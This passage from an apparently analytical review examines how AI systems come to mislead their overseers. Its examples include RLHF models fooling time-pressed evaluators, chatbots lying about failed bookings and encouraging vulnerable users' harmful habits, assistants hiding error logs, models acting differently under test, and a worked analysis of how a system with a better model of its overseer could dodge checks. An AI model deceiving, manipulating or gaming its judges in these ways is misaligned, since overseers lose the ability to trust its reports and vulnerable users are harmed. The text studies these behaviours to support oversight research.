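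o1-preview did badly in the hidden condition mostly because it rarely asked the target questions. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for humans, and a persuader who has revealed too much can no longer win. When o1-preview first saw an example of a successful game, it won 60% of the time. When it had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn, it won 80%, about as often as when it was shown the target's beliefs from the start. Moore and colleagues conclude that the model lacks planning theory of mind. Each variation had only 20 games, but the 80% win rate is hard to explain if the model could not plan around a target's beliefs at all, and it more likely failed to ask about them unprompted.

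Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with o3, a later OpenAI model, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. The model also did very well when it could see the rational program's beliefs and no better than chance when it could not. They then replaced the program with people, who either played an assigned role or acted on their own views. With these people, o3 was more successful than human persuaders.

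They interpret this as evidence that a model can persuade people without reasoning about their minds, for instance through rhetoric. The rational program ignored rhetoric and never volunteered information, whereas people may respond to a confident argument or mention what they care about without being asked. But o3's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it could see information about the target. Its clearest successes therefore came when the prompt already contained a model of the observer, so they don't show how well o3 would have done without one.

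### Changing the prediction or the observer

Researchers can also test an observer model by making the agent consult it. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, using a repeated game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. The language model played the employee against a program that anticipated how the employee would react to it. In one condition, the model chose its move directly. In the other, it predicted the employer's choice, and its move was the best reply to that prediction.

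| Model | Average payoff, choosing directly | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |

Predicting first helped every model, including the one whose predictions were worse than a coin toss, so the accuracy of the observer model cannot explain the whole gain. Groups of players that changed their choice more often also earned more, so the extra step may have helped partly by making the models harder to predict. The game does not involve deception as such, but the result suggests that studies that add a "theory of mind" component to an agent may be wrong to credit the improvement to better knowledge of other minds.

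The reverse test keeps the model the same and changes the observer. Shkolnikov ran such tests on two families of open-weight models, using a guessing game and a simulated stock trade. He measured which answers the models favoured before random word selection. Some behaviour that looked deceptive did not depend on the proposed mechanism. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

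This is the most direct evidence here that an observer's knowledge can affect whether a language model prefers to deceive. It does not show that the model represents the observer's beliefs in any detail, because the model could have learned from its training text that employees confess to managers who already know.

### Negotiation and hidden roles

Players in games with conversation already have a reason to mislead each other, so researchers do not need to write one into each question. A well-known early case is Cicero, a program that Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and then all move at once. Cicero combined a language model with strategic reasoning. Any program that plans its moves in such a game has to predict what the other players will do.

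Shi and colleagues cite Cicero's "premeditated betrayals" as an example of strategic deception, in which a system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and chooses the misleading output for that reason. A broken promise does not by itself establish the last two conditions. Shkolnikov describes a model that is told by a user to choose a secret number, replies that it has done so, and later says "7". This does not show that it had chosen 7 at the start. Similarly, a program that promises support and then attacks may have planned to attack all along or changed its plan after the promise. Researchers would need a record of the plan from when the program made the promise to show premeditation. They would also need to compare the program with a version that lacked predictions of other players to show that those predictions contributed.

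False statements are easier to identify in Among Us than in most hidden-role games. In Mafia, a player's claims about the others are usually impossible to check. In Sarkar and colleagues' version of Among Us, players move around a map and see particular events, so a researcher can compare what an imposter says with what happened. The imposters' reward comes from the crewmates' votes, so there is no separate observer model to remove, but removing this reward would show how much the incentive matters, as removing the bonus did for the red soldiers in Rescue the General.

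In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), Xu, Yu and colleagues tested their agent with parts removed. The agent combines a language model with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which chooses what to say in discussion, what to do secretly at night and how to vote. In one version, the language model alone decided what to say, and in another it made all the decisions. The agent won most when the trained policy handled everything. Another test prevented players from speaking during discussion. These comparisons measure the value of communication and trained choice, but not how much the agent gains from working out what the other players believe, because the language model could do that in every version, even when it couldn't speak about it.

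### Using beliefs to catch deceivers

The same kind of reasoning might help a model resist deception. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 250 games of Avalon, calling the two spies evil and the other players good. Language models wrote almost all of the dialogue. The program gave each speaker a role, a skill level and one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking, truthful misdirection and lying.

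One good player acts as an investigator. After every round, a language model writes down the investigator's reasoning about each of the others:

1. It explains the player's behaviour first on the assumption that the player is good, and then on the assumption that the player is evil.
2. It rates how suspicious the player is.
3. It states what the player believes.
4. For strong suspects only, it adds a second-order belief about how the suspect is trying to influence the others.

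The investigator then addresses the group and names its suspects. Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate this reasoning in 225 games and then improved it with reinforcement learning. They tested it on the other 25 games. A game counted as solved if the model named both evil players and nobody else. Random guessing would solve one game in six.

Without training, Qwen solved 6 or 12 of the 25 games, depending on the prompt. The best trained version solved 18, the same number as Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. With so few games, the differences at the top could easily be due to chance. Saad and colleagues also trained the best version only once. A similar version that did not also learn to label tactics solved 16 on average over three training runs.

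It is unclear how much of this comes from reasoning about beliefs, since the main results include no detector trained without the belief statements. The closest comparison is between two sets of rewards, both of which rewarded the model for stating second-order beliefs about strong suspects. The revised set also rewarded it for accurate explanations and for rating the evil players as more suspicious than the good ones. With this set, the version without tactic labels solved 64% of games, up from 33%. The improvement therefore came from checking the model's suspicions against the players' real roles rather than from adding another level of belief.

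Saad and colleagues also tested the detectors on 20 games played by people. The version that had done best on the artificial games identified the exact set of evil players in 35% of them. Untrained Qwen scored 20% with the same prompt but 40% with the other one. Training did improve detection in individual rounds, raising F1, a score that balances evil players found against innocent players accused, from 0.43 to 0.58. Saad and colleagues note that the artificial dialogue may lack the hesitations, changes of subject and emotional cues of human deception, so a detector trained on it may have learned how language models lie when someone assigns them a tactic.

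## When the reward comes from a human judge

Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people compare recordings of its attempts. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the viewers see where the hand was.

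The hand tried many movements, and training strengthened the ones that people preferred. From that camera angle, a hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it, so the viewers' mistake became part of the reward. Although nobody had built a model of the viewers into the hand, its policy came to fit their reactions, just as the whining dog's habit fitted its owner's.

### The reward model as a model of the overseer

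The method behind the robot hand is now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and developers use it widely to train language models. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer.
2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these preferences.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

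Researchers use a reward model to save human labour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), training required human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, because the reward model could score the rest.

In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers output $A$ to output $B$ depends on the difference between their scores:

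$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The reward model is an explicit observer model of the overseer. It predicts the overseer's judgements but not their beliefs, and it usually represents the average of many judges. A developer can delete it after training, as Aitchison and colleagues did with their belief predictor, and the policy will keep the behaviour it learned.

Suppose a chatbot can give a correct but hesitant answer or a wrong one that sounds certain and cites an invented statistic. Judges spot the error 30% of the time and then always choose the correct answer. When they miss it, they choose the wrong answer 80% of the time. The wrong answer therefore wins $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$ of comparisons, and a reward model that fits these judgements will score it higher by $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24.

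The reward model in this example predicts the judges' choices correctly, so a more accurate one would give the same result. Only better judges would help. If they spotted the error half the time, the wrong answer would win only 40% of comparisons and score 0.41 lower than the correct one. The two answers would score equally if judges spotted 37.5% of such errors.

The policy can therefore raise its score by being right more often or by making its errors harder to spot. If the correct and incorrect answers sounded equally certain, and judges who missed the error chose at random, the correct answer would win 65% of the time. So training on approval does reward correct answers. Bluffing raises the score mainly when the policy cannot find the right answer, or when an honest answer would have to sound unsure.

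### Judges who see only part of what happened

How many errors judges catch depends on what they can see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a judge who sees only some of what an AI system did. From the observations $O(\vec s)$, the judge forms a belief $B$ about the events $\vec s$ that produced them, and rates the system by how good those events probably were:

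$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s').$$

Here $G$ is the true value of a sequence of events. Ordinary RLHF treats the ratings as if the judge had seen everything, so it trains the policy to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide any error messages from the user. Suppose a working installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −5, and making no attempt is worth 0. Each attempt succeeds half the time. An assistant that leaves errors visible is worth 1 on average, and one that hides them is worth 0.5.

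The log is empty both when the assistant hides a failure and when it never tried. If the judge thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of being a hidden failure, she values the empty log at −1. Hiding errors appears to be worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 2.5$, so training favours it. Training would favour leaving errors visible only if she thought that chance was above 80%.

Lang and colleagues define *deceptive inflation* as a trained policy looking better than a truly optimal policy while causing the judge to overestimate it more. They also define *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up real value so that the judge will underestimate it less. For example, an assistant might print a long, unwanted log because the judge would otherwise assume it had done nothing. Overjustification leaves the judge better informed, so it is not deception.

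They prove that this kind of training can go wrong only in these ways, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. If a policy is optimal by the judge's ratings but not in truth, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly optimal policy that the judge would rate lower. This does not mean that RLHF always goes wrong, since the truly best policy may also get the highest ratings.

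The accuracy of a judge's ratings depends on what she believes about the policy. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average, like the calls of a poker player who knows how often her opponent bluffs. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Judges may instead base their expectations on earlier versions of the assistant that rarely hid anything, and the scores from a reward model trained on their ratings will keep reflecting those expectations as the assistant changes.

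Developers could instead account for what the judge believes when they interpret her feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy. Training that accounted for the judge's limited view found it in three of them. The researchers attribute one success to luck, because the feedback was not informative enough to identify the best policy. In these simulations, a better observer model made training safer because the training program used it to infer what the judge wanted, not just what would please her. But the judge was a program, and the researchers knew its beliefs exactly.

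Lang and colleagues show that *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly to fit people's comparisons without a separate reward model, leads to the same two failures.

### Convincing evaluators who are short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

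For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

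The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task. The last column of the table counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

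| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

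Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the results. Evaluators did not put in less effort either. Readers used the full three minutes for outputs from both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on those from after training.

The evaluators' comments suggest that RLHF made the reading model's invented evidence more relevant and its arguments more consistent. The model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was nonsense or supported the other answer. The comments also suggest that the programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One incorrect program written after RLHF passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem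 passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict people's tests. A simpler explanation is that people's tests and the two used in training were all easy, so a program written to handle easy cases would pass them. The policy would then not need to predict any person, let alone fully simulate a judge, which researchers discuss as the *human simulator problem*.

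### Training on the correct answer instead

Reinforcement learning in general might make any output more polished, which could have produced the same result. To check, Wen and colleagues trained the models again and rewarded them only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than before.

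This control removes the advantage of the false belief, as the test for deception did with the Paris driver. Most of the increase in convincing errors disappeared once convincing people no longer earned a reward, so rewarding outputs for looking right was the main cause of the increase.

However, the control in the reading task made the reward accurate and also stopped it from depending on the argument. The resulting explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The control therefore does not show that a better-informed judge who still rated the arguments would have prevented the problem. The programming task is a cleaner comparison, because both rewards came from tests and differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. In that task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

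Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs that the model wrote after RLHF. They used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, but it did little better than chance. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that the result shows only that a probe developed for one kind of deception failed to transfer to another. This reading is safer than concluding that the model has no internal sign that its program is wrong, because a different probe might still find one.

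### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems with the reading task, based on the code for these experiments. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It therefore could not check whether an answer was correct and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

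The policy also saw too little of each passage, because the training program cut it to roughly the first 480 tokens. According to a fuller version of the critique, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to answer 88.6% of the training questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. In the original experiment with the general reward model, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. The policy usually could not find the right answer, so persuasion was almost the only way to raise its score.

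Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also asked the policy to reason before answering and revised the reward model's prompt. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages short again, the policy learned to do little better than guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell during training.

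*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say the reward model's flaws were part of the design, because real judges rarely have time to check a long article. They also say that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest companies, and that they never rewarded or prompted the model to deceive people. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper does not mention these restrictions and presents its training as standard. In the earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite, the judges had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

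The critics have the stronger argument about whether this was standard RLHF. The reward model had no access to the passage, whereas even a judge with little time can look something up in it. The reward model was therefore a poor model of the human evaluators, who did have the passage. The policy still misled those evaluators more after training than before, which suggests that tricks learned against a crude observer model can work on better-informed people.

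The replication involved no human evaluators, which leaves an important gap. A policy can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. Even at 72% accuracy, people might find the 28% of answers that are wrong more convincing than the errors from before training. Chandna and colleagues argue that fooling the reward model is an important precondition for fooling people, and they found no sign of it after their corrections. But they looked for a rise in reward combined with a fall in accuracy, which would miss a policy that learned to argue better for the answers it still got wrong.

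They also repeated only one of the three settings. Training on the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The programming results, including the control, are therefore the best remaining evidence in the original paper.

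### Learning which users to mislead

A model can learn what persuades paid judges on average, but it usually doesn't know which judge will read its answer. When a chatbot learns from its own users' ratings, the conversation gives it some information about the person who will rate it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on user feedback with simulated users. A language model played each user and rated the replies. The researchers used the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the bottom sixteenth as negative ones, and repeated the training over several rounds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

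In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket or a table and received an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate it poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This is similar to the case of the software installer with hidden error messages, except that the chatbot could also lie. In another setting, users described habits such as gambling or drug use and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged these habits. It learned to do so within a few rounds.

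Real users would not all reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only some of their simulated users vulnerable and had the others give good ratings for sound advice. Even when 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and treated the rest appropriately. The way training examples were chosen may help explain why so few were enough. If vulnerable users give the highest ratings when they get what they want, 2% of users could supply nearly a third of the top-rated sixteenth of the examples.

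In these tests, the chatbot received a profile that described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent. Williams and colleagues then varied the clues, with vulnerable users making up half of the population:

- When the only difference was the user's favourite colour, red or blue, the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable group even faster than with the descriptions of character.
- When the opening message gave only subtle clues, it struggled to tell the groups apart in a single exchange but had no trouble with two.
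- When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on what users said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The policy therefore learned to treat people differently according to what each kind of person rewards. This is an implicit observer model, more fine-grained than a reward model that averages over all judges, but it need not represent anyone's beliefs. A policy that responds to "red" has learned an association, much like the model that gives wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The results with identical openings come closer to a model of an individual, because the chatbot had to learn something about the user during the conversation, though it still only had to sort users into two groups.

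Identifying vulnerable users is also much harder when they are rare. Suppose that encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If half of all users are vulnerable, a slight hint is enough. If 2% are, the hint must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. A profile that describes someone as gullible can be strong enough evidence, but a single reply may not be. Williams and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot could find a 2% minority through conversation alone.

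Selective behaviour is hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when three quarters of the training examples were safety data. Williams and colleagues then tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter acted as another observer, and training favoured the harmful behaviour it missed.

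Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often described how it would manipulate that person. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these passages may not be evidence of a plan. They had not used written reasoning in training, and they suspect that the model had learned to repeat in its reasoning the excuses it gave to users.

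### What carries over to current models

These experiments used small models by current standards. Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, and Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in several models, the largest with 27 billion. The theoretical argument does not depend on size, because any policy that learns from ratings can gain by exploiting mistakes in them. Chandna and colleagues accept this argument and add that production systems that learned from user feedback have exploited such mistakes. But they doubt that the experiments reveal much about how strong the effect is in standard training with paid judges.

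More capable models could reduce the effect or increase it. The corrected experiment suggests that a model has less need to bluff when it can read the whole passage. But developers also give better models harder tasks, where judges may miss more errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* gives a current example. An answer with invented references looks as well sourced as an honest one until someone checks them, which takes a lot of work and is left out of systems for collecting preferences.

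*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compares six publicly available versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, some trained only to imitate examples and others also given preference training with DPO. The study measured "faking", in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives an answer that would not work. The versions without preference training faked slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.44$). This is weak evidence against the idea that preference training generally makes models more dishonest, because a comparison of so few models could detect only a large effect. The study also did not measure whether people became worse at spotting the models' mistakes, so it does not test Wen and colleagues' main finding.

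## What an accurate model of overseers would change

Training on people's ratings can produce a system that misleads them without predicting what any of them believes. A system that could make such predictions accurately might be much harder to oversee. The argument for this has three steps:

1. In some situations, an AI system does better by its own objective if its overseer believes something false.
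2. To bring this about, the system has to predict what the overseer will believe and what she will check.
3. A more accurate observer model therefore makes deception succeed more often. It also reduces the number of failed attempts, which are how overseers usually find out that a system deceives them.

The first step depends on the objective and the situation. *AI Deception*, the survey by Chen and colleagues, lists an incentive, a capability and a trigger in the situation as separate conditions for deception. An observer model provides only part of the capability. The survey adds that capable systems with an incentive "inevitably" deceive when triggered, which goes beyond the evidence. The red soldiers in Rescue the General had a reason to mislead, but they did not learn to do it from the game's reward alone. But overseers can't assume that the incentive is absent, because Wen and colleagues'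 experiments suggest that training on human judgements can reward errors that judges miss.

The second step applies to planners but not to every system. The robot hand that moved in front of the camera did not predict anything, because training had already selected a movement that fooled its viewers. Prediction matters more when a system gets only one chance, or when its overseer differs from the ones it trained with.

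An overseer can also make herself hard to predict. If she picks one output in five at random for a careful check, an agent with a perfect model of her knows the odds of a check but not which outputs she will pick. Similarly, in Kuhn poker, an opponent who calls with the Queen a third of the time is safe even if the other player knows her strategy. But random checks don't protect against errors that she would miss even when she looked.

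### When failed attempts disappear

The third step is roughly right, but failed deceptions need not decrease steadily as the system's model of its overseer improves. Suppose a system has 100 opportunities to mislead its overseer, who will check the facts in 80 of them. The system gains 1 point for each success and loses 1 for each failure, so an attempt is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to succeed.

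- A system that cannot tell when she will check has a 20% chance of success each time, so it never tries.
- A system that predicts her checks correctly 90% of the time expects no check in 26 cases and is right about 18 of them. It tries all 26, and she catches it 8 times.
- A system that predicts them correctly 99% of the time tries about 21 times, and she catches it about once.

Failures therefore rise at first and then fall. The overseer gets a warning during the middle stage, but when failures become rarer she cannot easily tell whether the system has become more honest or better informed.

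A heavier penalty could remove the warning. If each failure costs 9 points, the system needs a 90% chance of success. At 90% accuracy only 69% of its attempts would succeed, so it still doesn't try. At 99% accuracy 96% would succeed, and it tries about 21 times. The overseer would then see a system go from no deception to deception that almost always works, with few failures in between. (All of this assumes a system that weighs its chances. One that misleads by reflex, like the whining dog, would go on failing as often as before.)

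If failures become rare, overseers need some other way to detect deception. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies produced by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, these detectors barely beat models given only instructions, and larger models with instructions often outperformed them. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers cannot even measure how well any detector works, because they lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

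### Reporting the truth or reporting what a person would believe

An overseer might train a system to report the information it has, instead of trying to detect its deception. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how this could fail. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A search then picks the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best.

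Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

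People can supply reliable answers for training only in simple cases that they fully understand. At least two reporters would fit those answers:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor represents about the world and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. When a thief has taken the diamond but the video looks normal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. This *human simulator problem* gets worse if the people who label the training data make mistakes. If they get 10 questions in 1,000 wrong, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990, so training favours the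 simulator.

The human simulator works only if it has an accurate model of people. A reporter with a poor model would often guess the labellers' answers wrongly, and training would push it to use what the predictor knows instead. An accurate model therefore removes one pressure towards honest answers, even if nothing in the system gains from people believing something false.

The danger comes from the search rather than the simulator, which has no incentive to mislead anyone. The search favours any plan that people approve of after hearing the reporter's answers. If the reporter answers that videos from a tampered camera are accurate, the search can choose plans that involve tampering. The SmartVault as a whole would then mislead its owner because this improves its ratings, although its reporter was only reproducing human answers.

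Adding cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on having more sensors than a powerful search can fool. Another proposal rewards reporters for giving varied answers, since a simulator's answers depend only on what people can see and should be easier to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its answers would vary without being more truthful.

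These arguments show that a bad reporter could pass training, but not that training would produce one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites several findings that models often hold knowledge they do not express. Models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and their internal activity can indicate whether a statement is true even when their text is misleading. But researchers can check these signals only against facts that people already know, and the two reporters agree on those facts.

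### The case for AI that does not model people

Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into AI that does not model people. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge results, such as approving a design that looks good. A human model, in their sense, captures those procedures, and a system that optimises for them may satisfy the judges without giving people what they want.

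Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. Its designers test it on invented cities, and its plans look sensible and come with supporting evidence. They say these results are better evidence that a plan is good if the system knows about transit but not about people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of its plans are good, and that auditors approve 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. An approved plan is then good 87% of the time. If the system also knows what impresses auditors, and they approve 80% of its bad plans, the figure falls to 63%, even though the system designs no more bad plans than before.

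Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of *independent audits*, because the system has optimised for the same judgement that the auditors use to check it. Avoiding human models does not remove the problem completely, because engineers who keep revising a system until its plans pass the audit also select for plans that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against the auditors every time it makes a plan.

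They also worry that a programming error could do more harm in a system that knows what people want and which mistakes they make. In a system that knows nothing about people, the same error might lead it to pursue some abstract goal. They argue that accurate human modelling is close to manipulation "in design space", so a small change could turn one into the other. They add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself deserve moral concern and might contain agents with goals of their own.

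There is a strong case against building AI that doesn't model people, and proponents of the idea make part of that case themselves. People want AI to do things that are hard to specify without reference to people. Even designing a transit system requires some knowledge of human needs, because the system has to suit its passengers. An AI that proves theorems or arranges atoms could avoid such knowledge, but it is unclear how anyone would use it to make the future better. AI that models people may also perform better, and developers would then be reluctant to give it up.

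Honest communication also needs a model of the observer. A doctor explaining a diagnosis has to predict how the patient will interpret her words, and to correct a mistake, she has to recognise what he wrongly believes. An assistant that learns someone's preferences from their choices must also consider what they knew when they chose. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, training that accounted for what the judge could see found the best policy more often than ordinary training.

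Even the direct translator must know the categories people think in to answer usefully. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor represents what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack". An assistant that corrects people's mistakes would also need to know how people go wrong when they watch a video, which the translator does not need to know.

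A system also learns about its overseers from their oversight, because every correction reveals something about what they notice. To keep the system ignorant of people, developers would have to give up much of the feedback they use to make it safe.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should do human modelling very well if it is a good idea and avoid it entirely if it is a bad one, though they do not claim that their argument is decisive. Their point about independent audits holds up better against the objections than their conclusion does, because developers can act on it without removing people from the model. For instance, developers can keep some auditors and tests out of training, so that the system has no chance to optimise for those judgements.

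### One observer model for two purposes

In robot motion, honest and deceptive uses of an observer model can closely resemble each other. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) studied *legible* motion, which makes a robot's goal obvious early. For example, an arm reaching for the right-hand cup of two might swing further right than necessary so that a person can tell sooner which cup it will take. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, whose method Savas and colleagues later used for comparison, planned deceptive motion with the same kind of observer model.

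The model predicts $P(G^* \mid \xi_{0:t})$, the probability that a person gives the real goal $G^*$ after seeing the path $\xi$ up to time $t$. The legibility of the whole path is an average of these probabilities,

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0:t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt},$$

where $f$ gives more weight to early moments. A robot that wants a person to understand it chooses a path with a high value. Putting a minus sign in front of the probability makes the robot look for a path that hides its goal.

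The Paris driver could use the ambiguity model's formula either to reveal his destination or to hide it. If he drives 5 km straight towards the station, a tracker gives a probability of 0.88 that he is going there. If he leads a convoy and wants the cars behind to know his destination, he can instead take a 5 km road that brings him 4 km closer to the station and only 1 km closer to the opera. This makes his journey a kilometre longer but raises the probability to 0.95. If he wants to mislead a pursuer, he can take a road that brings him 4 km closer to the opera and 1 km closer to the station, which lowers the station's probability to 0.05.

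Developers can also use predicted beliefs to discourage deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* compares five measures of deception with human ratings. Belief misalignment, which measures how far a speaker moves a listener's beliefs away from the truth, correlated best with the ratings (0.79), while counting false statements reached 0.61. Developers can train against deception by penalising belief misalignment, though rewarding it would train a model to deceive.

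Kumar and Garrabrant mention a sign error as a toy example of a bug, and such an error would turn a legible robot into a deceptive one. A robot without an observer model could not make that error, nor could it plan to make its intentions clear, so the example supports both sides of the dispute. It also suggests that an auditor who finds an observer model should next find out what the system uses it for.

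### What current systems model

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which models mentioned this in their written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. They also found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were in a test, so a test may make a model look safer than it is.

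To recognise a test, an AI only has to detect that a situation resembles one, perhaps because the story is artificial or the temptation too convenient, and this doesn't require a model of a person. Part of the rise could also be because the AI had become more likely to write down what it detected.

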